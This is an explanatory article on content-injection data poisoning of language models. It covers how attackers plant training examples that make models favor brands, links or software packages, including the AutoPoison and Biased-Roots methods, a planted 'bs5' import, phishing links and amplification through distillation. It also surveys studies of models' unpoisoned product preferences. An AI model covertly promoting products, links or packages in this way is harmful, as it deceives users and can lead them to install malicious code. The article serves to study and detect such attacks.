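# Content-injection poisons that make models favor particular products, libraries or sources

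## What is a content-injection poison?

A content-injection poison is tampered training data that makes a model name a particular brand, website or software package more often than it otherwise would. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, and it still does its tasks about as well as before. Tampering with training data is called data poisoning, and much of the research on it concerns attacks that make a model fail, for instance by mislabeling certain inputs. An early study of content injection, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), used McDonald's as its test brand and presented AutoPoison, an automated way of writing the tampered examples.

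The effect is easiest to see in a request that has several right answers. Suppose a programmer asks for a Python function that takes the source of a web page and returns the text of its second-level headings. One answer is:

```python
from bs4 import BeautifulSoup

def headings(source):
    page = BeautifulSoup(source, "html.parser")
    return [h.get_text() for h in page.find_all("h2")]
```

Another is:

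```python
from lxml import html

def headings(source):
    page = html.fromstring(source)
    return [h.text_content() for h in page.iter("h2")]
```

For a page with the headings "Soup" and "Bread", both functions return the same list, so both pass a test that checks the list. But one imports Beautiful Soup and the other imports lxml, two packages (bundles of reusable code) that other people maintain and that the programmer must install before the function will run. The request doesn't specify a package, so the model chooses one. Suppose that over a thousand such requests it picks Beautiful Soup 800 times, lxml 190 times and some third package 10 times. If someone with an interest in the third package gets examples into the training data that raise its count from 10 to 300, every programmer still receives a working function.

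### The definition

Two quantities describe the change. Task success is whether an answer passes the checks set for the task, here the test on the list of headings. The choice rate is the share of answers to a class of requests that name or use a given item, the target. A content-injection poison leaves the former about where it was and raises the latter:

> P(success | request, poisoned model) ≈ P(success | request, clean model)
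>
> P(target | request, poisoned model) > P(target | request, clean model)

The clean model has the same architecture and training run as the poisoned one, but without the attacker's material. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker supplied or altered. Researchers can train both models and compare them, but a customer who has only the finished product can't. A high choice rate alone doesn't prove that a model was poisoned, because clean models also favor some options.

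The "≈" holds best where the items are interchangeable. In the McDonald's experiments, one poisoned model listed McDonald's first when asked for famous Swedish companies. This is content injection in the loose sense, but it is also a wrong answer. An attacker who wants the target to appear everywhere will eventually push it into answers where it does not belong, and the attack succeeds less often there. Requests for parsing libraries, hotels, running shoes or news sites leave far more room, because they seldom have one correct answer.

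### Where outsiders can reach the training data

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own kind of data, and an outsider's chances of slipping poisoned text into that data vary by stage. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data for every stage.

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 6.89% from code on GitHub. Anybody can publish a web page or a code repository. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that an attacker doesn't even need to own the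 page, since many sites publish comments from strangers. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages. When they replaced the comments in stored copies with their own text, 71.9% of it survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give an attacker about a 0.13% chance per page of getting a comment into the training set. Earlier work had found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior, and they estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many in. They posted nothing on live sites, whose defenses against bots might lower the odds.

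Results from Graf and colleagues suggest that a brand preference planted only in web text may not survive the later stages of training. They trained small models on text that favored one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often a model gave the higher probability to a scripted answer favoring the promoted name. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so 52.5% of the time without poison and 71.5% when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. After a round of clean instruction tuning, the gap nearly closed, to 51.3% without poison and 54.0% with it. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after that round, while the largest kept under 15%. These models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and the test compared scripted answers rather than counting free recommendations.

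Next comes instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model on pairs of prompts and replies so that it answers requests rather than just continuing text. This dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining data, so a few examples have more influence. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, consider contractors the realistic route for an attacker, because vendors supply these datasets, thousands of remote workers write them under little supervision, and a slanted reply can pass for a matter of taste. Developers also pool datasets that others have released. Ettinger and colleagues took prompts from open collections, filtered them heavily and had models generate reasoning for the answers. A developer who regenerates replies this way discards anything a contributor slipped into the originals,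 but then depends on the model that writes the new ones.

Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person or a judge model preferred, and raises the probability of the preferred answer. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) treats this as a separate stage open to poisoning, with human annotators as the source of the data. A dishonest annotator could poison the data without writing anything, by preferring whichever of the two parsing functions above uses his package, and no reviewer could call the vote mistaken.

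In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model attempts a task, a program or a judge model scores the attempt, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The files, tools, simulated websites and grader that surround the task form the environment. Outsiders build many of these environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe specialized startups, older data vendors that now build environments, and software companies that partner with AI laboratories. They think these software companies probably often help create the tasks or environments around their own products, though the details are not public. Such a company has a commercial interest in which product the model learns to choose, even if nobody there intends harm.

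Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student may train on the teacher's text alone or also on the probabilities the teacher assigned to alternative tokens. An outsider doesn't have to supply anything during distillation, because the student can learn the planted behavior from the teacher's outputs. In experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, the student produced the planted content more often than the teacher did.

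### Neighboring cases

Content-injection poisoning is most closely related to poisoning that causes errors. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted examples that tied the phrase "James Bond" to positive labels. Their poisoned models, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, then classified nearly all negative texts containing the phrase as positive, across thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change, so models poisoned in either way can score well overall. The difference is that a reader can see that a James Bond text has the wrong label, but a reader who finds an import of lxml sees a working program.

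Prompt injection does not change the model's weights. The attacker places text in a web page or document that the trained model reads while answering, and the influence ends when that text is no longer in the model's context. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), injected text raised the rate at which GPT-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, recommended a brand from 17% to 40%. The same technique made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 recommend the brand less. A poison, by contrast, is in the weights, so it is present in every copy of the model and in every conversation, even when the model has read only the user's question.

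A model can also develop a preference without an attacker. If most web tutorials parse pages with Beautiful Soup, a model trained on the web will probably do so too. From outside, this may look identical to poisoning. In a poisoning case, somebody added material to the training data to raise the choice rate, and the rate would have been lower without it. Querying the model therefore can't fully establish whether it was poisoned, and an investigator also needs evidence of where the data came from.

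*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* notes that a company could use the same methods on its own model to insert promotions, but does not discuss this further. This case raises questions of consent and disclosure more than of technique. If the company tells its users, the promotions are advertising. A company that hid them would be deceiving its users, but this would still differ from the usual attack, in which an intruder tampers with a developer's training data, because the data would be exactly what the company wanted.

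### Triggers and breadth

Some poisons act only in the presence of a trigger, which may be a word, a topic or some other feature of the context. In the James Bond attack, for example, the model behaves like one trained without the poison unless the phrase appears. Other poisons have no trigger and make the model choose the target more often whenever it could name it. A trigger makes a poison harder to discover by accident, but limits its effect to users whose requests happen to contain the trigger.

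Poisons also vary in breadth. Chaudhari and colleagues tested a broad form, meant to insert the planted content into as many kinds of task as possible, and a narrow form confined to one. In their example of the narrow form, a model summarizes a product review in which a buyer complains that a glass was so thin it broke and cut their feet. The model reports the defect correctly, then suggests looking for alternatives on "Gibble Shopping". It is supposed to answer normally on any other task. The researchers call the attack trigger-free because it needs no special phrase, although in the wider sense used here the task itself is the trigger.

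The narrow form has two advantages for an attacker, on this account. It needs fewer examples because they all target the same kind of request, and general quality checks are unlikely to test the one domain where the behavior appears. A broad poison reaches more people, but that also gives more of them a chance to notice that the chatbot keeps mentioning the same shop.

### What the attacker gains

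A seller gains sales from this kind of poison, and even a small shift matters when a model has many users. If a model answers a million requests for running shoes in a month, recommending one brand two percentage points more often produces 20,000 extra recommendations, and no single customer has reason to be suspicious. Customers still see the brand's name, though, and can compare prices, read reviews or buy something else.

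A publisher can gain visits from a poisoned model that directs users to its web domain. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* compares this to search engine optimization carried out through training data. The publisher may want the visits to earn advertising money or to influence readers through what the page says. The links may also be malicious. Chaudhari and colleagues included links to phishing pages, which are designed to steal passwords, in the content they planted.

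The third kind of gain is the most serious because it requires no persuasion. When a program imports a package, the user or an automated coding agent installs it, usually by name from a public registry, and whoever controls that name decides what code is installed. The attacker's package can parse web pages correctly and also run malicious code. A seller needs many recommendations to earn a living, but this attacker may need only one installation on the right machine, so even a choice rate of one in a thousand could be useful.

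### Why a correctness score misses the shift

Suppose each answer uses one of several items, and let s be the pass rate of the answers that use a given item. The overall success rate is the average of these pass rates, weighted by how often the model chooses each item. If a poison moves a share d of all answers from item A to item B, overall success changes by

> d × (s_B − s_A)

When the two items serve equally well, the second factor is zero, and the score does not change, however large d is. Small differences in quality barely change it. If 30% of answers move from a package with a 91% pass rate to one with a 90% pass rate, the score falls by 0.3 points. Ettinger and colleagues ran their benchmarks three times on each of 14 models and found a typical standard deviation of 0.46 points between runs on HumanEvalPlus, a test of programming ability, so a 0.3-point drop would not stand out from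 the noise. The score would fall noticeably if the target did its job badly or was not installed on the test machine, which gives an attacker a strong reason to promote something that works.

Many benchmarks don't require the model to choose between products, libraries or sources. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, a model with tampered replies in 10% of its tuning data scored 25.36% on MMLU, against 25.39% for its counterpart tuned on clean data. These close scores are limited evidence that the tampering didn't reduce the model's general ability, because guessing among four options yields about 25% and neither model had much ability to lose.

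A reinforcement learning verifier that runs only the tests also can't detect a preference for one package. One researcher, speaking about good and bad engineering rather than sabotage, told Barber and Denain that "there's probably many solutions that pass the unit tests." Both parsing functions earn full reward, so the reward provides no signal to correct a preference for either package. Detecting the shift requires recording what each answer imports over many runs of the same request.

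## Which products and libraries do models favor without any poisoning?

Models have strong preferences among products even when nobody is known to have tampered with their training. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) recorded which Python libraries eight models from 2022 to 2024 imported for 525 programming tasks. The prompts asked for an external library without naming one. Every model's top three were NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which are all used for data work. Of the tasks for which a model imported NumPy, 35% to 45%, depending on the model, had a reference solution that didn't use it. A reference solution is only one way to do a task, so using NumPy there isn't an error. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries in total, which the researchers consider few, but the tasks explain much of this because their reference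 solutions use only 34.

Open-ended requests are better evidence of what models favor. The researchers asked each model 100 times for the initial code of five projects. For a web scraper, which is close to the heading parser above, all eight models imported Beautiful Soup in every response, although the researchers also listed lxml and Scrapy as suitable. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask and 9% used FastAPI, a newer rival that was gaining GitHub stars faster. The same few libraries also came up when the researchers repeated the 525 tasks on two models, with the prompt reworded to make the external library optional.

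The researchers also tested whether models use the languages they recommend. For five projects where the researchers consider Python a poor fit, Python was still the most-used language in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project. They then asked the models to rank languages for the same projects, and the top-ranked language was the most-used one in only 7 of the 40. GPT-4o-mini ranked C++ first for a low-latency trading platform but wrote Python in all 100 responses. When the prompt told it to list the best languages before writing any code, it used C++ every time.

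The order in which models recommended libraries correlated significantly with how often they actually used them in 9 of 40 combinations. This probably understates the agreement. For a database project, all eight models ranked SQLAlchemy first and used it in at least 99% of responses. But none of the correlations for that project was significant, because the measure compares whole rankings and the models never used most of the libraries they listed.

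### Service providers

Preferences among online services matter more commercially, because many services charge for use. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, put 17,014 prompts to seven models and analyzed 591,083 responses. The prompts covered 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. Where the user supplied no code, they measured how unevenly a model spread its choices with the Gini index:

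> G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of providers, ordered from least to most used, and xᵢ is how often the model used provider i. The index G is 0 if the model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 as use concentrates on a single provider. If one of ten providers gets 91 uses out of 100 and the others get one each, G is 0.81. The median in the study was 0.80. In speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its responses. A high index doesn't mean the preference was a mistake, since the index would be just as high if the favorite were plainly the best.

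The other tasks came with code that already used some service, and the models sometimes replaced it without being asked. One of the researchers had seen this himself when he asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug code built on Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool, and the model rewrote it to use a paid Google service. Across 571,057 responses, Zhang and colleagues counted 11,582 such replacements, or about 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate, 3.9%. Google's services were the most common replacements, and Microsoft's were replaced most often.

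Replacements were most frequent in debugging and in translation from Python to Java. Some of the translation replacements may have been unavoidable, since a Python library doesn't always have a Java version. The replacement rate was 0.3% when models only had to add unit tests. The researchers also tried different instructions on a smaller set with many prompts that tended to cause replacements. Telling the models to keep the named service cut the average rate from about 30% to 10%. Telling them to be fair and objective did not lower the rate, which was about 44% with that instruction.

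### The developer's own products

A preference for Google looks different when Google made the model. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, built a benchmark called VIBench to measure whether models favor their own developer's ecosystem. It has 20 Python scenarios, such as file storage and messaging, in which several companies offer comparable services. Ten of the models come from developers that sell such services or have a close partner that does. Three others, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, serve as controls because their developers have no service in the benchmark. The bias is a difference between two choice rates:

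> bias = P(own ecosystem | affiliated model) − P(same ecosystem | control models)

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, used Google's services in 47.0% of its direct answers, compared with an average of 28.2% for the controls, a bias of 18.8 percentage points. The researchers collected 15,600 direct answers and 2,000 agent runs in which a model built a ten-file repository.

| Model | Own ecosystem | Bias in direct answers (points) | Bias as an agent (points) |
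|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
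| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |

When answering directly, six models significantly favored their own ecosystem and two significantly disfavored it. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google's services nearly four times as often as Amazon's. When acting as agents, all seven tested models leaned toward their own ecosystem, although Qwen 3.6 Plus's small preference became slightly negative when the test was repeated with different agent software.

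The estimated size of the bias depends on which control model is used. Mistral's model chose Google in 33.7% of direct answers and xAI's model did so in 18.9%, though neither company has a stake in Google's cloud. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias would be 13 percentage points measured against Mistral's model alone and 28 against xAI's alone. The study's significance tests resample prompts and runs but not control models, so they don't account for this uncertainty.

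Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file it wrote, Google's share in later files with unrelated jobs was 90.3%. Some of that may reflect the model's general preference for Google, since the figure excludes runs that began with another provider.

### Coding agents on open requests

Commercial coding agents show similar gaps. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave the same prompts and repositories to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6. Each agent chose a tool its maker had acquired more often than the other agent did. Codex made Statsig, OpenAI's tool for managing feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), its main recommendation in 20 of 75 answers. Claude Code never did, although it mentioned Statsig in 21. Claude Code chose Bun, Anthropic's program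 for running JavaScript, in 19 of 30 answers, and Codex chose it in 4. These samples are small, and the 75 answers come from five phrasings tried three times on each of five repositories. Ong's firm, Amplifying, sells such benchmarks to software vendors. Ong says the gaps don't prove deliberate steering.

The preferences also change from one model to the next. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent 2,430 open-ended prompts to three Claude models in February. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the study with a later model, Claude Fable 5, and the leading answer changed in 6 of 19 categories. In caching, Redis led the first study with 42% of picks, but Fable 5 wrote its own cache 57% of the time. Other favorites became stronger, such as Stripe, which rose from 91% of payment picks to 100% (21 of 21).

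Agents seem to be more restrained in repositories that people actually use, where developers have already made many of the choices that an empty project leaves to the model. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents' imports followed the norms of each programming language, and that the libraries they newly added were mostly for testing and development tools.

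### Where the preferences come from

The most obvious possible explanation for these preferences is how often each product or library appears in the training data. The eight models that Twist and colleagues tested ranked libraries similarly, which fits with shared sources such as public code on GitHub. Zhang and colleagues compared models' choices with market share and found a mismatch. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%, but Amazon appeared in over 30% of the models' cloud-hosting code and Azure in only 2%. Frequency could still be the cause, because market share doesn't measure how many public Python examples use each product. The researchers accept that they can't identify the cause without the training data.

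Good documentation could lead models to favor a product because it supplies more usable training examples and makes the product easier to use for a model that looks things up while answering. VIBench is a partial test of this, since some of its prompts listed the documented alternatives. In direct answers, the list reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias from +30.9 points to −3.5, but Nova Pro's rose from +4.9 to +16.8. As an agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of about 39 points with or without the list. So ignorance of the alternatives can't fully explain the bias. The test doesn't show whether better documentation in the training data would have changed the preference.

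Preference training could add bias if the people or judge models comparing answers prefer familiar tools. A developer may also train on its own code, manuals and product examples because it has plenty of them and knows they work. VIBench can partly separate these influences from general popularity. Subtracting the control models' choice rate removes the preference all the models share, and any remaining preference suggests an influence particular to the developer. But the result doesn't show whether the cause was internal code, the raters' preferences or a decision to promote the company's products.

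Amplifying compared Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data ends at the same date. On 248 shared prompts, the models agreed 95% of the time on whether to use an outside product and 80% of the time on the exact tool. These results don't establish Amplifying's conclusion that the training data does not fix the choice of brand, because two datasets with the same end date can have different contents, and random variation between answers would also produce some disagreement. A proper test would compare models trained identically except for one change, as poisoning experiments do. None of these studies of ordinary preferences could do that.

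### When a preference is a bias

A popular library is often the better choice. It has more users to find its bugs, more people to maintain it and more answers to common questions. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that sticking to established libraries tends to produce more reliable code. A model may also write better code for a library that appears thousands of times in its training data, so a programmer could be worse off if the model spread its choices evenly for the sake of fairness. Market share reflects old contracts and prices as well as quality, so it isn't a natural standard for the model's choices either.

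*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of coding agents, does not compare choices with an even split because candidate libraries are rarely equally suitable. The study would instead measure how often an agent picks its favorite and whether the favorite stays the same across two agents and two programming languages. That would establish a consistent preference, but calling it a bias also requires claiming that the preference exceeds what the merits of the options justify.

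To support that claim, a study has to hold the task fixed and use options that can all do it, at similar cost and with similar upkeep. It also has to fix the wording, the existing code, the agent software and the order of any listed options. Order alone can have a large effect. In VIBench's agent runs, a group of affiliated models chose their own developer's service 67.3% of the time when it was listed first and 30.2% when it was listed last, so the benchmark randomized the order in its main runs. It could not make the services equally popular or mature, and Catal and colleagues say their controls only reduce this problem.

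The language experiment avoids part of the difficulty by comparing the model's choice with its own ranking. If a model ranks C++ as the best language for a trading platform and then writes Python, its ranking doesn't explain the choice. But Python may still be a sensible way to start a prototype, and the prompt asked for "initial code".

### Why a skewed choice rate proves so little

Suppose an investigator finds that a model chooses one product most of the time and suspects that somebody planted the preference. How much the finding should raise that suspicion depends on how common such preferences are without poisoning:

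> odds(planted | skew) = odds(planted) × P(skew | planted) / P(skew | not planted)

In Amplifying's test of Fable 5, the leading answer took at least half of the picks in 12 of 20 categories, or 60%. When high choice rates are this normal, they are weak evidence of poisoning. If 60% of unplanted leaders and 90% of planted leaders reach that level, and an investigator initially thinks one leader in 1,000 was planted, then finding a leader at that level multiplies the odds of poisoning by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The probability rises from 0.1% to 0.15%. The 90% and 1-in-1,000 figures are invented for illustration.

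Preferences that arise without poisoning give a poisoner deniability. A contractor who slipped extra Flask examples into a dataset could point out that models choose Flask anyway. A developer whose model favors the developer's own cloud could attribute this to training on manuals it already had, and might well be right. Innocent companies, in turn, can't use the model's answers to clear themselves. Intent is even harder to establish than tampering, because a company might include its own examples without trying to increase sales. A change in favorites between two releases doesn't prove tampering either, since favorites also shift when nobody is known to have interfered. Comparing a suspect model with a clean counterpart would help.

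A high choice rate is stronger evidence of poisoning when the product is obscure. If only 0.1% of unpoisoned products with hardly any users would get at least half of the picks, the same calculation puts the probability of poisoning at about 47%. But a malicious package can be worth planting even if models choose it far less often, and an investigator might then never see its name. Models also sometimes invent package names without any poisoning, so an unfamiliar name could have an innocent explanation.

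## How do poisoned training examples make a model promote a brand, link or package?

Poisoning experiments compare a poisoned model with a matching model trained without the poisoned examples, so any difference in choice rates beyond chance comes from those examples. Studies of ordinary preferences have no such clean model for comparison. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* introduced content injection to this line of research with its AutoPoison experiments.

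### How AutoPoison writes an example

AutoPoison starts from an ordinary training pair, an instruction and a good reply. The attacker gives the instruction to a separate language model, the "oracle", with an added request to mention the target. The attacker then pairs the oracle's reply with the original instruction, without the added request. GPT-3.5-turbo was the oracle in most experiments, and a much smaller open model, Llama-2-chat-13B, worked about as well.

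Because the added request is gone, a reviewer sees only a harmless question and a fluent reply to it. Its absence also changes what the model learns. Instruction tuning adjusts the weights to reduce

> loss = −Σ log P(tokenᵢ | instruction, earlier tokens of the reply)

summed over the tokens of the reply. If the instruction asked for McDonald's by name, the model could predict the name from the instruction, and the example would teach it only to do as it is told. Suppose instead that the instruction asks for dinner-party ideas and the reply proposes a McDonald's-themed party. Nothing in the instruction predicts the name, so training can reduce the loss on those tokens only by making the name likelier in replies to requests that don't mention it. The other tokens belong to a reasonable answer, and they teach the model to answer well, as a clean example would.

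It also helps the attacker that a machine wrote the reply. Text from one language model is usually fairly probable under another, so the model needs only a small adjustment to reproduce it. The researchers compared AutoPoison with a cruder method that inserted the phrase "at McDonald's" at a random point in each original reply. To measure fluency they used perplexity:

> perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ))

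A perplexity of 4 means that the measuring model's next-token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The original replies scored 3.90, AutoPoison's 4.86 and the crude insertions 7.38.

AutoPoison's replies read more smoothly than those with crude insertions but scored worse on the other two measures of text quality. Coherence, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of its instruction, was 0.62 for the original replies, 0.58 for the crude insertions and 0.51 for AutoPoison. On MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of texts resembles a reference set, the crude insertions scored 0.96 and AutoPoison 0.80. Inserting one phrase leaves the rest of a good reply intact, whereas the oracle writes a new reply to promote the brand.

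A grader looking at replies one at a time would hardly notice the poisoning. When GPT-4 graded the oracle's answers to a standard set of test questions, ordinary answers averaged 8.07 out of 10 and answers with the injected brand averaged 7.95, a difference much smaller than the variation among ordinary answers. The poisoned set is suspicious because hundreds of unrelated replies mention the same restaurant chain, a pattern that is visible only when many replies are read together.

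### What the AutoPoison experiments found

The researchers tuned three models from Meta's OPT family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples. They poisoned 1% to 10% of these (520 to 5,200) and kept the total constant. They gave the tuned models about 15,000 instructions that people had written for a different dataset and measured the share of replies that mentioned McDonald's at least once.

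This choice rate rose with the poison rate under both methods, and AutoPoison had the larger effect. The test instructions came from a different source from the training data and covered a different mix of tasks, so the models had not just memorized which questions went with the brand. The replies also stayed fluent. When the poison rate rose from zero to 10%, the largest model's perplexity went from 2.55 to 2.78 and its coherence from 0.68 to 0.66, while MAUVE stayed at 0.81.

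The researchers also tried three other targets: a restaurant name that is rare on the web, an invented brand called "Snake Emporium", and the address of a YouTube video. All three worked, and the invented brand had the largest effect. The video result is surprising because the researchers counted only replies that reproduced the address exactly, and the address ends in an arbitrary string of characters. The model also described the link in plausible ways, as a guide to planning a first date in San Francisco in one reply and as a recipe in another.

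Some of these replies were poor, though. Asked for the only three ingredients of Chantilly cream, the 1.3-billion-parameter model listed sugar twice and then offered the link. A model this weak makes such mistakes without poison too, so the poison may not have caused this one. Experiments on such a model also provide little evidence about whether a competent assistant would stay competent after being poisoned.

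Larger OPT models were more susceptible to the attack, but Llama-2-7B, the newest model in the study, was more robust than OPT-6.7B and the original Llama-7B when the poison rate was 5% or less. These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The OPT experiment varied size within one family, whose members share most of their design. The Llama-2 experiment compared models of about 7 billion parameters that differed in almost everything else, including pretraining data. A larger model in a family may learn a pattern from fewer examples, while a newer family may start with behavior that is harder to change. A larger Llama 2 could therefore be easier to poison than Llama-2-7B but still harder to poison than an OPT model of the same size. The study tested only three OPT sizes and found one robust newer model, which is too little evidence to establish either finding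 as a general rule.

### Twenty-five examples in ten thousand

AutoPoison spread its target across all kinds of instructions. Biased-Roots, an attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, targeted only summaries of product reviews and needed far fewer poisoned examples. The researchers tuned Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks, of which only 25 (0.25%) were poisoned. These were review summaries that advertised an invented company, Gibble, and a language model had revised them repeatedly to make the advertising less conspicuous.

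The tuned model then advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its summaries for the target task. A smaller student model, Gemma2-2B, trained on this teacher's replies to 5,000 prompts from ten tasks, including the target task. The student advertised Gibble in 76.9% of its summaries. Neither model did so on other tasks, even closely related ones such as summarizing film reviews. Clean versions of both models never mentioned the company. The researchers used 500 test prompts for each rate, so an observed 0% could reflect a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

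The poisoned models were about as accurate as the clean ones on 500 questions from five MMLU subjects. This is better evidence than the OPT scores because Gemma2-9B does far better than guessing. Several filters also missed the poisoned examples.

The figure of 0.25% makes the attack look more efficient than it was, because the teacher's clean examples included no review summaries of the target kind. The researchers had kept the teacher's 20 tasks separate from the student's ten, and the target task was one of the student's. The 25 poisoned examples were therefore the only examples of the target task in the whole set. The model had probably learned to summarize reviews during Google's own training, but nothing in the new data contradicted the advertisements. The attack would have been harder against a company whose tuning set already contained several hundred honest review summaries.

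### What distillation does to the planted behavior

The broad version of Biased-Roots used 50 poisoned examples from all ten of the student's tasks. On those tasks, the teacher advertised Gibble in 69.2% of its replies and the student in 73.6%. The increase was larger on 50 tasks that were not part of this training for either model, from 5.6% in the teacher to 33.4% in the student.

The composition of the two training sets suggests why. The teacher saw 50 advertisements among 10,000 examples. If it advertised in 69% of the replies it wrote for the student, then about 3,460 of the student's 5,000 examples contained an advertisement. That would make advertising Gibble look like a normal part of answering any question, which likely explains why the student also advertised on new tasks. By the same calculation, the narrow attack put about 350 advertisements in the student's target-task examples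 and none in the other 4,500, which would explain why the narrow behavior grew stronger without spreading.

The student's rate exceeded the teacher's in every pairing that Chaudhari and colleagues tried, including pairings of models from different companies.

| Planted content | Teacher | Student | Teacher's rate (%) | Student's rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, target task | Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-2B | 69.4 | 76.9 |
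| Advertisement, target task | Qwen2-14B | Gemma2-2B | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| Advertisement, target task | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-7B | 55.6 | 74.6 |
| Phishing link, target task | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-7B | 82.8 | 92.2 |
| Import of "bs5" in code | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-7B | 58.0 | 77.0 |
| Advertisement, unseen tasks | Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-2B | 5.6 | 33.4 |
| Advertisement, unseen tasks | Qwen2-14B | Gemma2-2B | 1.6 | 46.8 |

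Some of the smaller gaps could be noise. In the first row, the rates varied across three runs by about 10 points for the teacher and 7 for the student, which is as much as the gap between them. The jumps on unseen tasks are far too large to be noise.

Training the student on the teacher's token probabilities as well as its text made little difference. It raised the advertising rate on the target task by 4.2 points in the narrow attack but lowered the rate on unseen tasks from 36.6% to 32.8% in the broad one. The student's starting point had a larger effect. A student trained from a pretrained model without instruction tuning advertised on 50.6% of unseen tasks, compared with 36.6% for one trained from an instruction-tuned model.

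The broad attack would be hard to hide from users, because few would mistake its promotions for helpful advice. In one published example, the model correctly finds two numbers in a list that add up to 53, then recommends Gibble Sheets for working on spreadsheets with colleagues. In another, it correctly answers a true-or-false question about a man with blood on his hands, then promotes a Gibble app for learning about germs.

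### Links and package names

The same method worked for code and for a phishing link. The link was an address under Gibble's invented domain, and the poisoned models presented it as a place to read more about returns or orders.

For code, Chaudhari and colleagues tuned the teacher on 5,000 Python examples and trained the student on 2,500 more. A program that uses Beautiful Soup normally begins with `from bs4 import BeautifulSoup`. The poisoned examples taught the teacher to write `from bs5 import BeautifulSoup`, where "bs5" stood for a hypothetical, unverified library. The poisoned teacher did this in 58% of its answers and the student in 77%, while the clean models never did. A programmer skimming the code could easily miss the changed digit or take it for a newer version.

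This experiment fits the definition of content injection less well than the advertisements do. A program that imports a missing package stops with an error, so a unit test would fail unless the test machine had a package called bs5. The result shows that a few poisoned examples can make a model write a chosen package name into its code, but not that the resulting programs still work. They could work if an attacker published a functioning package under that name.

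In another experiment, the planted content was an idea with no fixed wording. When summarizing recipe reviews, the models learned to suggest a meat dish to go with the recipe, even when the recipe was vegetarian. The teacher suggested one in 46.8% of its summaries and the student in 72.4%. This would benefit a meat seller, but a search of the training data for brand names would find nothing.

### Tying a brand to a topic

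Other attacks make the promotion depend on a trigger. Chaudhari and colleagues cite an early example, "model spinning", in which a model slants its output when the input contains a chosen word. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who described it in 2022, considered propaganda as well as advertising and assumed that the attacker controlled the whole training process. A data poisoner needs much less access, because supplying some of the training examples is enough.

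Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, tied a brand to a phrase that customers would use anyway. Their models learned to recommend McDonald's when a request contained the words "fast food". An AI agent chose the phrase, wrote the examples, revised or discarded the unnatural ones and started the training. The researchers mixed between 10 and 200 of these examples with 1,000 clean ones. They measured how often the trigger produced the intended recommendation, in percent:

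| Model | 10 poisoned | 50 poisoned | 100 poisoned | 200 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 66.1 | 89.0 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.3 | 74.1 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
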